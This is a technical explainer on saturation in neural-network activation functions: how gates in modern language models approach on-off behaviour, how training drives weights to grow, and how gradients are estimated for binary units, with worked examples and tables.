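When a logistic unit's computed output s is exactly 1, its computed slope s(1 − s) is exactly 0, so the unit blocks the error signal on that input as completely as a step unit does. The unit is still not exactly binary, because other inputs produce intermediate outputs.

Rounding is itself a staircase function. As noted earlier, hidden units that only add and scale are useless in exact arithmetic. Hwang and colleagues prove that this is not true in floating-point arithmetic, where a network without any activation function can reproduce any target function, rounded to the available numbers, on inputs between −1 and 1. Their proof shows that such networks exist, but not that gradient descent would find them.

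### Functions with an open "on" side

The rectifier outputs exactly 0 when it is off, at any numerical precision, but when it is on, it can output any positive number.

GELU and SiLU are smooth versions of the rectifier. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, while SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies z by the sigmoid s(z). For large positive z, both are close to z. As z decreases from 0, both fall to a minimum, about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU, and then rise back towards 0. Apart from rounding, they are exactly 0 only at z = 0, and the small negative values can carry information.

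| Function | z = −4 | z = −1 | z = 1 | z = 4 | Off state | On state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.982 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 1 |
| Tanh | −0.999 | −0.762 | 0.762 | 0.999 | Approaches −1 | Approaches 1 |
| Rectifier | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Exactly 0 | No upper limit |
| GELU | −0.0001 | −0.159 | 0.841 | 4.000 | Approaches 0 from below | No upper limit |
| SiLU | −0.072 | −0.269 | 0.731 | 3.928 | Approaches 0 from below | No upper limit |

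*Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) adds a sharpness factor to SiLU, which amounts to using z × s(gz). As the gain g rises, this function approaches the rectifier, whereas the logistic function approaches the step function. The difference from the rectifier is at most 0.28/g at any input, so a high enough gain makes it small everywhere. The logistic function still differs from the step function by nearly 0.5 at inputs very close to zero, whatever the gain, because it is continuous and passes through 0.5 at zero.

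A SwiGLU unit computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, a gate value and a linear value, using different weights for each, and outputs SiLU(gate) × linear. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) explain in *GLUScope* that the output can be any positive or negative number, and that the two sums can have four combinations of signs. With a gate value of 4, linear values of 5, 0 and −5 give outputs of 19.6, 0 and −19.6. With a gate value of −4 and a linear value of 5, the output is −0.36. A unit can therefore output zero when its gate is open, and a small nonzero value when its gate is nearly closed.

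The size of a large "on" value affects how well a trained network performs. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) suppressed the gate's response to large positive values in trained language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, and performance fell at both sizes. But models trained from the start with a gate that rises to a peak and then falls back to zero learned about as well as the SwiGLU models. So a network can learn without an unlimited "on" side, at least at these small sizes, but one trained with it comes to depend on it.

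Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Each share can approach 0 or 1 but can't reach either. With two scores, the larger share is the logistic function of the difference between them, so a lead of 4.6 gives the higher score a share of 99 per cent. With more scores, the lead has to be larger. Against 1,000 other scores that are all equal, a share of 99 per cent requires a lead of 11.5.

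### What can saturate in recent open models

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, alternates attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Most of what researchers call neurons are in the feed-forward layers. According to *ExpertWeaver* (2026), most high-performing language models now use gated units in these layers, usually SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze list Llama and OLMo as SwiGLU models. Google's Gemma uses the same design with GELU in place of SiLU.

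Ordinary SwiGLU gates can saturate only on the off side, where SiLU flattens near zero. Some models add an upper limit. DeepSeek (2026), the company behind the DeepSeek-V4 models, capped the gate at 10 and clamped the linear value between −10 and 10, which made training more stable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also describes a SwiGLU with clamping. The gate is exactly flat above the cap, but it can still take any value from slightly below zero to about 10, so it is not an on-off switch.

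Logistic gates, which can saturate at both ends, appear mainly in and around attention. Some models multiply each element of the attention output by its own gate. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), such gates cut the average size of the output from 0.71 to 0.05, a factor of about 0.07. A logistic gate gives that factor at z = −2.6, where it is still well short of off. But the gates must have closed further on some values than on others, because multiplying every ungated value by the average gate pushed fewer values close to zero than the real gates did.

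Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models that all use SwiGLU, one of which also has an attention gate. The developers rejected the logistic function for this gate because it cannot exceed 1 and starts near 0.5, which halves the output of attention at the beginning of training. They used softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, with β = ln 2. This equals 1 at z = 0, approaches 0 for very negative z and has no upper limit, so the gate can close but has no fully open state. DeepSeek made a similar change in its model's router, replacing a logistic function with the square root of softplus. But DeepSeek-V4 also uses new logistic functions to keep the factors that scale each layer's input and output positive and bounded.

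When a gate acts repeatedly, even a small difference from 1 can have a large effect. *Super Apriel* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention, a type of layer that keeps a running memory of the text and multiplies each part of it by a gate between 0 and 1 at every token (a word or piece of a word). Leaving aside the layer's other updates, a gate of 0.9975, the logistic function's value at z = 6, would retain 78 per cent of the stored value after 100 tokens but only 8 per cent after 1,000. At z = 6.25, the exact logistic value would retain about 15 per cent after 1,000 tokens, but a program that rounded the gate to bfloat16 would get exactly 1 and retain the whole value.

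Attention usually uses softmax, which can saturate when one position gets nearly all the weight. An ordinary softmax cannot switch off a whole attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer), because the weights must add up to 1. OpenAI and DeepSeek both add a learned term to the denominator, which lets the weights add up to less than 1. If 100 positions all score 0 and the extra term has a score of 10, the positions together get a weight of 0.0045, so the head is nearly, but not exactly, off.

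These models do make exact on-off choices, but in selecting components, not in their activation functions. Both companies divide every feed-forward layer into many small networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. OpenAI's router picks the four highest-scoring experts out of 128 in the larger model and 32 in the smaller one. DeepSeek uses six of 256 or 384, plus one that is always active. The scores vary smoothly, but the selection is all or nothing. In DeepSeek-V4, the seventh-ranked expert contributes exactly 0, however close its score is to the sixth's.

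## How training saturates units and what that costs

A logistic unit usually starts training with small weights, so most of its pre-activations fall where the curve is steep. Training can then enlarge the weights, which raises the gain and moves the outputs towards 0 and 1. The curve is flatter near those values, so the process slows down, and a hidden unit that saturates at the wrong value takes a long time to correct.

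### One weight and one example

A logistic unit with a single weight w, no bias and an input of 1 has pre-activation w and output a = s(w). The loss this time is cross-entropy, the usual choice for yes-or-no targets. With a target of 1, it equals −ln a, which is zero when a is 1 and grows without limit as a approaches 0. Its derivative with respect to w is −(1 − a), so each step of gradient descent raises w by an amount proportional to the remaining error, 1 − a.

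If the steps are very small, gradient descent follows a smooth path known as gradient flow, where the time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Since 1 − a = 1/(1 + e^w), the weight changes at the rate

dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^w and integrating from w = 0 at t = 0 gives

w + e^w = t + 1.

| Output | Weight w | Time t with cross-entropy | Time t with squared error |
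|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 10 | 71 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 103 | 5,209 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1,005 | 502,016 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 10,007 | about 50 million |

With cross-entropy, each further nine in the output a (0.9, 0.99, 0.999) takes about ten times as long as the one before. With the squared error from the earlier examples, ½(1 − a)², each nine takes about a hundred times as long as the one before, because that loss's derivative includes the slope a(1 − a) as an extra factor. In exact arithmetic, the output never reaches 1 under either loss.

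The output doesn't reach exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic either, at least with cross-entropy and a learning rate of 1. It would round to 1 at w = 17.33, but the weight stops at about 14.56, where the output is still about 5 × 10^(−7) short of 1. At that point, each increase is less than half the gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers of that size, so adding it leaves the stored weight unchanged.

### Weight growth on separable data

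Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same thing happens with any number of weights and examples if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some setting of the weights puts every example on the correct side of the threshold. No finite weights minimize the cross-entropy for such data, so gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, and the pre-activation of every training example moves further and further to the correct side.

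After t steps, the list of weights is

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest list of weights that gives every example a pre-activation at least 1 away from zero on the correct side. In the one-weight example ŵ is 1, so w should be close to ln t. At t = 1,005 both are 6.91.

The examples closest to the boundary have pre-activations that grow like ln t, where t is training time, so their errors shrink roughly like 1/t. An example twice as far from the boundary has a pre-activation about twice as large, so its error shrinks roughly like 1/t². Most of a training set can therefore be deeply saturated while a few borderline examples still supply nearly all the gradient.

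These borderline examples also determine how large the weights become, and a unit becomes steep quickly if some of its training examples lie close to the boundary. If the input in the one-weight example is 0.1 instead of 1, ŵ is 10 and the weight has to grow ten times as large to produce the same output. The weight then reaches 47, the gain that the unit with normally distributed pre-activations needed in the previous section, at about t = 11,400. With an input of 1, it would not reach 47 until t was more than 10^20.

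The direction of the weights settles even more slowly than the loss. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls like 1/t, while for almost all datasets the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls like 1/ln t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training on separable data as a long period in which the weights grow and slowly rotate.

The theorem covers a unit with fixed inputs, such as an output unit above layers that no longer change, but not hidden units in general. It also depends on separability. Without it, weights can stop growing even when the loss is cross-entropy. Suppose an input of 1 has the target 1 in nine cases out of ten and the target 0 in the tenth. The average cross-entropy is then lowest at an output of 0.9, so the weight stops at 2.20. Next-word prediction is often like this, because different words can follow the same passage.

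### Norm growth in transformers

The norm of a network's weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured this norm at 104 checkpoints from the training of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, so four times as many steps gave twice the norm, and it grew faster in later layers. Soon after training began, the direction of the weights changed very little from one checkpoint to the next.

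If every weight grows at the same rate, this multiplies them all by a common factor c. Merrill and colleagues define the saturated version of a network as the limit of its output as c goes to infinity. In this limit, logistic and tanh functions become step functions, and an attention head puts all its attention on the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among positions that tie. They prove that a network whose weights all grow without bound at the same rate approaches its saturated version.

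To measure how close real models had come to saturation, they multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the resulting internal vectors with the original ones. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged over 100 English sentences. Before training, the similarity was about 0 for the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and somewhat higher for T5. After training, it was at least 0.9 in the final layer of T5 and XLNet. In RoBERTa it was 0.94 in the next-to-last layer and 0.65 in the last. BERT had lower values, perhaps because it was trained for less time than RoBERTa. Small models with 38 million parameters reached 1.00, and according to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) they did so early in training.

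A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, and 0.65 to 49 degrees, so the large models were only partly saturated. The comparison is also between whole vectors, so it gives little information about individual units. Multiplying a rectifier's weights by 1,000 makes its "on" value larger but does not turn it into a switch, and the normalization that follows removes the common factor. In a transformer with rectifiers, mainly the attention becomes discrete.

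An attention head can be saturated without being close to on or off. In the small models trained on newspaper text, most heads attended either to about one position or to about 41, the average number available. The heads that attended to about 41 count as saturated because all the positions tie, but they give each position a weight of only about 0.024.

The weight norm in T5 also seems to grow for a different reason than it does on separable data, where growth is logarithmic and along the existing direction of the weights. When an update is at right angles to the current weights, the squared norm rises by the squared length of the update, by Pythagoras' theorem. If the updates have constant length, the norm therefore grows like the square root of time. Merrill and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between T5's updates and its weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then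 fell to nearly zero, which fits this explanation. A random walk in many dimensions would drift away from its starting point in the same way, so a growing norm alone doesn't show that on-off outputs reduce the loss.

### Weight decay and normalization

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction of its size at each step. With decay coefficient λ, the weight in the one-weight example changes at the rate 1/(1 + e^w) − λw, so it stops growing when the two terms are equal.

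| Weight decay λ | Final weight | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Approaches 1 |
| 0.001 | 5.24 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.966 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.837 |

These figures are for plain gradient descent. Most language models use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size and applies weight decay separately. In the one-weight example, the gradient always has the same sign and changes slowly, so after this division its size is close to 1, however small it was. The weight then rises until λw = 1. With λ = 0.1, it stops at 10. The output there is 0.99995, compared with 0.837 under plain gradient descent with the same λ, so the decay hardly limits saturation.

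In a large network, most gradients are much noisier than this. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) analyzes the opposite extreme, in which updates are pure noise. Noise makes the weights grow and decay shrinks them until the norm of a unit's weights settles at about √(ηC/2λ), where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and C is the number of weights. With a learning rate of 0.00045 and a decay of 0.1, a typical weight would be about 0.047, while a weight with a perfectly consistent gradient would reach 10. Weight decay therefore keeps weights that only accumulate noise much smaller than weights that training pushes steadily in one direction.

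Merrill and colleagues trained small transformers with AdamW for one pass through the data and found that a high enough weight decay stopped the norm from growing. They reported growth at λ = 0.01, the default in PyTorch, but also placed the threshold between 0.001 and 0.01, and these two statements are hard to reconcile. Current models often use a stronger decay. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, was trained with a decay of 0.1 and the learning rate above as its peak. The norms of the weights that produce its attention scores stopped growing after roughly 120 to 180 billion of the 400 billion training tokens. Those of the value weights, which determine what information attention passes on, grew throughout training, but more and more slowly.

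Two studies of Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, also found that weight growth can stop or reverse. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that in models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the typical size of most weights peaked after 20,000 to 50,000 steps and then fell towards a floor. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026), one group of attention weights in the smallest model shrank by 46 per cent from its peak, while the weights of a 6.9-billion-parameter model were still growing at its last checkpoint. T5's square-root growth is therefore not a general law. Whether a model's weights are still growing when training ends depends on its optimizer, its size and how long it trains.

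Normalization can prevent large weights from causing saturation. If a network rescales a weighted sum to a standard size, doubling all the weights in the sum doesn't change the result. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) found that the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers kept growing late in training, and attributed this to drift in directions that normalization makes irrelevant. The scores for the next word, whose size does matter, seemed to level off. The usual design of a SwiGLU unit normalizes the gate's inputs but not its weighted sum, so larger gate weights can still push the gate further into its flat region.

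*OPEN-1B* normalizes the query and the key, the two vectors whose product gives an attention score. Many models then multiply the normalized vectors by learned gains, which have no upper limit and act on the scores like the gain of a logistic function. In an earlier version of *OPEN-1B*, these gains kept growing and attention collapsed onto a few positions. The developers traced the growth to their low-precision code, which wrongly returned zero gradients for the queries. They fixed the code and removed the gains.

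Without gains, each 128-element vector in *OPEN-1B* has a length of √128, so after the usual division by √128, no score can exceed √128, or about 11.3. If 1,000 other positions score 0, the top position can get at most 98.8 per cent of the attention.

All these newer measurements concern weights and scores, so they don't show how close a current model's activations come to on or off. Repeating the comparison by Merrill and colleagues on a current model would show this.

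### Pushing units towards 0 and 1 on purpose

Some applications need codes made of zeros and ones, and training can favor them directly. In *Semantic Hashing*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton wanted to store similar documents at memory addresses that differ in only a few bits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input after passing it through a narrow layer. The input listed how often each of 2,000 words occurs in a document, and the narrow layer had, for example, 128 logistic units.

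In this task, a unit that uses the whole range from 0 to 1 can pass on more information than one that stays near the ends, because 0.4 and 0.6 can stand for different things. Salakhutdinov and Hinton removed this advantage by adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the pre-activation of each code unit during the last stage of training.

If a unit's pre-activation is 1 before the noise is added, the noise makes it negative in about 40 per cent of cases, so the output is unreliable. At a pre-activation of 12, the noise changes the sign in only about 0.1 per cent of cases, and the output usually stays very close to 1. To pass on information reliably, a unit needs large positive pre-activations for some documents and large negative ones for others. Gradient descent can find weights that produce these pre-activations because the logistic function is smooth.

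The noise values stayed fixed for each document, which suited the optimization method. The network could in principle have adapted its weights to them, but there were far more noise values than weights. After training, most activations were close to 0 or 1. Salakhutdinov and Hinton then set each one to 0 or 1, using a threshold of 0.1 because many more activations were near 0 than near 1.

They also tried a penalty on middling values and found that noise worked better, although they gave no figures. Their penalty was the entropy of the output,

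−a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a),

which is highest at a = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Its derivative with respect to the pre-activation is −z × a(1 − a). Minimizing it raises a positive z and lowers a negative one, so on each input it moves the unit towards whichever extreme is already nearer. This may explain why noise did better. Noise makes middling values unreliable without favoring either side, and leaves the choice to the reconstruction error. The pressure from the penalty also contains the slope, so it fades as the unit saturates.

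Training can saturate units without added noise if something else makes middling values unreliable. *Discrete Autoencoders for Sequence Models* (2018) used a later version of semantic hashing in which the code units supplied rounded values in half of the training passes. This worked both with noise of standard deviation 1.5 and with no noise. The method uses a stretched logistic function, which *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models using Discrete Latent Variables* (2018) gives as 1.2 × s(z) − 0.1, limited to the range 0 to 1. When z is more than 2.4 from zero, the function is exactly 0 or 1 and its slope is exactly zero.

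A third option is to multiply the pre-activation by a gain that rises during training, so the unit starts with a gentle curve that is easy to train and ends close to a step function. At z = 0.3, the slope is 0.24 with a gain of 1, rises to 0.75 with a gain of 5, and then falls to 0.05 with a gain of 20. The gain therefore has to rise slowly enough for the network to learn before the slope becomes too small. Training can also undo the effect by shrinking the weights, and weight decay adds to this shrinking.

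### Small slopes multiplied across layers

In a deep network, saturation weakens the error signal further at each layer. The logistic slope is at most 0.25, so ten layers multiply the signal by at most 0.25^10, or about one in a million, not counting the weights. If every unit on the way has a pre-activation of 4, and thus an output of 0.982, the factor is about 3 × 10^(−18). In the lecture slides *Parameter initialization*, Fleuret gives the general rule that gradients vanish exponentially with depth when activations are in the saturated range.

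Larger weights can only partly compensate for small slopes. A weight of 4 cancels a slope of 0.25, but the slope is 0.25 only at a pre-activation of zero. If the sending unit's output then rises from 0.5 to almost 1, the receiving unit's pre-activation rises by almost 2. Its slope drops to about 0.105, and the product of weight and slope falls from 1 to about 0.42.

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), Glorot and Bengio calculated how typical starting weights affect the error signal. A common method at the time drew each weight at random from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. With layers of equal size, this multiplies the typical size of the error signal by 0.58 at each layer, even if every activation function has a slope of 1. With logistic units at their steepest point, the factor is 0.14, and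 ten layers reduce the signal to about four billionths of its original size. Glorot and Bengio proposed larger starting weights, still widely used, that keep the factor at 1 when the slope is 1.

A weight's change depends on both the error signal and the activation that arrives through the connection, so a small error signal does not always mean a small change. Glorot and Bengio found that, at the start of training, error signals in tanh networks with the old starting weights shrank as they passed down through the layers, but the weight gradients were about the same size in every layer. Activations shrink by the same factor on their way up, so the lower layers have weaker error signals but larger inputs. Logistic units lack this compensation because their outputs start near 0.5 in every layer.

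Current transformers largely avoid the long product of slopes because each layer adds its output to its input. The error signal can therefore also travel back through the addition, which has a slope of 1. Saturation can still block the route through a particular layer. In attention, the derivative of a softmax share p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), the same expression as the logistic slope, and it is only 0.0099 at a share of 99 per cent. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) suggests that training can become unstable when growing attention weights produce larger scores, which saturate the softmax and shrink the gradients. It presents this as a plausible mechanism, not a complete proof.

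### Saturation layer by layer in 2010

Glorot and Bengio also watched saturation develop during training by periodically recording their networks' activations on the same 300 test images. The networks had up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and their main task was to identify the shapes in small computer-generated images.

In a logistic network with four hidden layers, the outputs of the top hidden layer fell almost to 0 very early in training, while the average output of the layers below stayed above 0.5. The top layer remained saturated until about the 100th epoch (a fixed period of training) and then slowly recovered. In a network with five hidden layers, the top layer never recovered.

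Glorot and Bengio hypothesized that the top hidden layer saturates because the lower layers at first transform the image arbitrarily, which makes the top layer's activations of little use for predicting the answer. The output layer can do better at first by relying on its biases, so gradient descent pushes the hidden activations towards 0 to reduce their interference. An activation of 0 leaves a tanh unit at its steepest point but saturates a logistic unit, so the layers below a logistic unit get hardly any signal to learn from. The hypothesis fits two of their other observations. Tanh networks did not have this problem, and neither did logistic networks whose lower layers had learned useful features in an earlier stage of training.

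Tanh networks saturated in a different order, from the first hidden layer upward, and Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. By the end of training, the networks' activations were mostly near −1, 0 or 1. This is direct evidence that ordinary training can drive many hidden units to their extremes without added noise or penalties, although the cluster around 0 means the units were not simply on or off.

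The 2010 results come from small image networks with activation functions that are now rare in hidden layers, so they are weak evidence of how saturated a current language model is. They do show that saturation can arise within the first few epochs, before a unit has learned anything useful.

### Why cross-entropy helps only the output unit

At an output unit, the choice of loss can remove the slope from the error signal. For a target t of 0 or 1, the cross-entropy is

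L = −t ln a − (1 − t) ln(1 − a).

It falls at the rate (t − a)/(a(1 − a)) as the activation rises. Backpropagation multiplies this by the slope a(1 − a), which cancels the denominator and leaves

δ = t − a.

For a unit with output a and target t, the error signal is t − a with cross-entropy and (t − a) × a(1 − a) with squared error. If the target is 1 and the pre-activation is −6, the output is 0.0025. The error signal is then 0.9975 with cross-entropy but only 0.0025 with squared error, about 400 times smaller. Glorot and Bengio found that cross-entropy worked much better for classification, and that it had fewer flat regions than squared error when they plotted the losses against two of a network's weights.

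The cancellation works because the loss contains the logarithm of the output unit's activation, and the loss has no such term for hidden units. Cross-entropy increases the error signals that reach a hidden unit from above, but the unit's small slope still multiplies them.

Suppose a hidden unit is off on some input and the loss would fall if it were on. For simplicity, assume the weighted sum from above stays at 1 and only the unit's bias changes. The pre-activation then rises at a rate of a(1 − a). The table compares the time this unit takes to return to the midpoint, where its output is 0.5, with the time taken by an output unit that has a target of 1 and a cross-entropy loss.

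| Starting pre-activation | Starting output | Time for the hidden unit | Time for the output unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 11 | 2.9 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 63 | 5.0 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 415 | 7.0 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 22,046 | 11.0 |

The output unit's recovery time grows roughly linearly with its distance from the midpoint, while the hidden unit's grows exponentially. In a real network, the hidden unit might recover faster because its incoming weights also change, or because other inputs fall on the steep part of its curve. But it might never recover if other units correct the error first, because the error signal from the layers above then shrinks.

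Rumelhart and colleagues noted in 1986 that weights change most for units near the middle of their range, which are "not yet committed to being either on or off", and believed that this made learning more stable. A unit at a pre-activation of 6 or −6 has about a hundredth of the slope of a unit at 0, so the same error signal from above changes its weights far less. This helps preserve what a correctly saturated unit has learned, but it slows the correction of a wrongly saturated unit just as much, because the slope depends only on the pre-activation.

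## Training units whose output is exactly 0 or 1

A hidden unit whose output is always exactly 0 or 1 can learn, but not from the exact gradient of the deterministic network, which is zero. The most common solution is to replace the unit's true slope with an invented nonzero one when computing the gradient. Researchers have also switched units on at random and estimated the gradient of the average loss, or trained a smooth version of the unit and rounded its output later. A few methods send no error signal through the unit.

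### An invented slope

The straight-through estimator keeps the step function when the network computes its output, but during backpropagation it treats the step as having a slope of 1, so the error signal passes through the unit unchanged. Bengio and colleagues named the method and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton.

The exclusive-or network with a misplaced hidden threshold of 2.5 and a logistic output unit is an example. When both inputs are 1, exact backpropagation multiplied the signal of 0.244 by zero, but now the signal gets through and lowers the threshold. The two input pairs with a single 1 each send a signal of −0.177, and the pair with no 1 sends 0.177. The four signals add up to 0.066.

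With a learning rate of 1 and all other weights fixed, the threshold falls by 0.066 at each update and reaches 1.97 after eight updates. The hidden unit now switches on when both inputs are 1, which puts the network's output on the correct side of 0.5 for all four pairs. The four signals then cancel, so the threshold stays at 1.97. The loss does not change during the first seven updates, so its derivative could not have produced them.

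For an output step unit with target t, output h and loss ½(t − h)², the straight-through error signal is t − h. This is the perceptron rule, and *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu et al., 2019) traces the method back to it. The straight-through method newly applies the same invented slope in hidden layers.

Later versions use other slopes in the backward pass. A popular choice is a slope of 1 when the pre-activation is between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere, so a unit far from its threshold gets no training signal. Researchers on spiking networks, whose units send pulses over time, call these substitutes surrogate gradients. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (Sahoo, Paulus and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from single thresholds to whole programs with discrete answers, such as one that ranks a list.

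### One random unit, worked through

The straight-through slope is invented, so the training signal it produces can be too large, too small or even of the wrong sign. If the unit is random, the signal can be checked against the exact derivative of the expected loss.

Take a unit whose output h is 1 with probability p = 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The probability is the logistic function of the pre-activation z, so z = ln 9, or about 2.20. The loss is (h − 0.3)², which is 0.49 when the unit is on and 0.09 when it is off. As before, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to z is the logistic slope times the difference between the two losses:

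p(1 − p) × (0.49 − 0.09) = 0.09 × 0.40 = 0.036.

The derivative is positive, so gradient descent should lower z and make the unit switch on less often.

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, needs only one of the two losses, the one from the run that took place. The expected loss is the sum of each output's probability times its loss. The derivative of a probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the derivative of the expected loss is the average of

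(derivative of the log-probability of h) × (loss for h).

For a logistic probability, the first factor is h − p, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049 when the unit is on and −0.9 × 0.09 = −0.081 when it is off. Its average is 0.9 × 0.049 − 0.1 × 0.081 = 0.036, the exact derivative, but the estimate has the wrong sign when the unit is off, which happens in one run out of ten.

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss leaves the average estimate unchanged, because h − p averages to zero. Bengio and colleagues derived the baseline that gives the least variance, an average of the losses weighted by (h − p)². For this unit the baseline is 0.13, and the estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 when the unit is on and −0.9 × (−0.04) = 0.036 when it is off. The noise disappears, but only because nothing else affects the loss. In a network with many random units, the loss also varies with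 the other units' outputs, and no constant can remove that variation.

The straight-through estimator uses the derivative of the loss with respect to h, 2(h − 0.3), which is 1.4 when the unit is on and −0.6 when it is off. Multiplying by the logistic slope gives 0.126 and −0.054, which average 0.108 when weighted by the probability of each output. This has the right sign but is three times the true gradient. With a slope of 1, the average is 1.2, or 33 times the true gradient. A smaller learning rate could compensate if every unit's estimate were too large by the same factor.

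| Estimate | Unit on | Unit off | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | 0.049 | −0.081 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Score function, baseline 0.13 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Straight-through × logistic slope | 0.126 | −0.054 | 0.108 | 0.054 |
| Straight-through, slope 1 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Straight-through × logistic slope, both outputs weighted equally | 0.070 | −0.270 | 0.036 | 0.102 |

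The last row follows *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi, 2025). The exact formula uses the change in loss between h = 0 and h = 1, here 0.40. The straight-through estimator replaces this change with the derivative at whichever value h takes in that run. Since the unit is usually on, the steep derivative at h = 1 dominates the average. Weighting the two derivatives equally gives (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.40, and this method is exact for any quadratic loss. But the unit is off in only a tenth of runs, so the derivative at h = 0 must be multiplied by five each time it occurs, which makes the estimate noisier.

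Bengio and colleagues wrote that the straight-through estimator has the right sign when the network has a single layer of such units. In this example, however, its average is proportional to p − 0.3, so it has the wrong sign when p is below 0.3. At p = 0.2, the exact derivative is 0.064, while the straight-through estimate (with the logistic slope) averages −0.032, which raises p when it should fall. Training therefore settles around p = 0.3, because the estimator treats the unit as if it could output 0.3, the value at which the loss is zero. The expected loss there is 0.21, whereas a unit that always stayed off would have a loss of 0.09.

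The straight-through estimate has the correct sign if the loss keeps rising, or keeps falling, all the way from h = 0 to h = 1. This is more likely in a large network, where each unit has a small effect. Suppose a unit adds 0.1 to a sum that is already 0.5 too high, and the loss is the square of the total error. Switching the unit on raises the loss by 0.11, from 0.25 to 0.36, and the derivatives at the two ends are 0.10 and 0.12. If the unit is on with probability p = 0.9, the straight-through estimate averages 0.0106, close to the exact gradient of 0.0099. The score-function estimate is correct on average, but without a baseline its standard deviation is 0.078, about eight times the gradient, and this ratio grows as the unit's influence shrinks.

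Bengio and colleagues compared these methods on handwritten digits in 2013. Their network had 2,000 hidden units, each multiplied by a gate that a second, smaller network computed. A penalty kept each gate open about 10 per cent of the time. The aim was to skip the computation for units whose gates were closed, much as current language models skip unselected experts.

| Type of gate | Test error (per cent) |
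|---|---|
| Binary, straight-through with slope 1 | 1.39 |
| Rectifier, no noise | 1.60 |
| Rectifier with noise | 1.87 |
| Binary, score function | 1.89 |
| Logistic, no noise | 1.92 |

The binary gates were random during training but used a fixed threshold at test time. Training with the score function needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gate network than for the rest, as one would expect from such a noisy gradient estimate. The straight-through gates classified 21 more of the 10,000 test digits correctly than plain rectifiers did. Both kinds of binary gate clearly learned, although the comparison with the logistic networks is less direct because those networks had a tenth as many gates and no penalty.

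### Training a smooth version and rounding it

Continuous relaxation replaces the binary unit with a smooth one that becomes steeper during training. The simplest form raises the unit's gain, as described in the previous section. A more elaborate form starts from a random unit and smooths only its final step.

A random unit can work by adding a random number ε to its pre-activation and switching on if the sum is positive. If ε follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal, the unit is on with probability s(z). The relaxed unit replaces the step with a logistic function and outputs

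y = s((z + ε)/τ),

where τ is called the temperature and 1/τ acts as the gain. Backpropagation treats ε as one more fixed input and differentiates the rest as usual. Gumbel-softmax extends this method to a choice among several options. It adds a random number from another distribution, the Gumbel, to every score and then applies a softmax with a temperature. With two options, it reduces to the formula above.

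Applied to the unit with p = 0.9 and loss (h − 0.3)², the relaxation gives these derivatives:

| Temperature τ | Average derivative | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.084 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.74 |
| Exact derivative of the binary unit | 0.036 | |

The average approaches 0.036 as the temperature falls, but the noise grows. At a low temperature, the slope is almost zero except in the rare cases where z + ε is close to the threshold, when it is very large. Walker and colleagues describe the same trade-off and note that this noise often destabilizes training. A hybrid method outputs an exact 0 or 1 in the forward pass and uses the slope of the relaxed unit in the backward pass. Its average is wrong at every temperature, but it typically balances bias and noise better.

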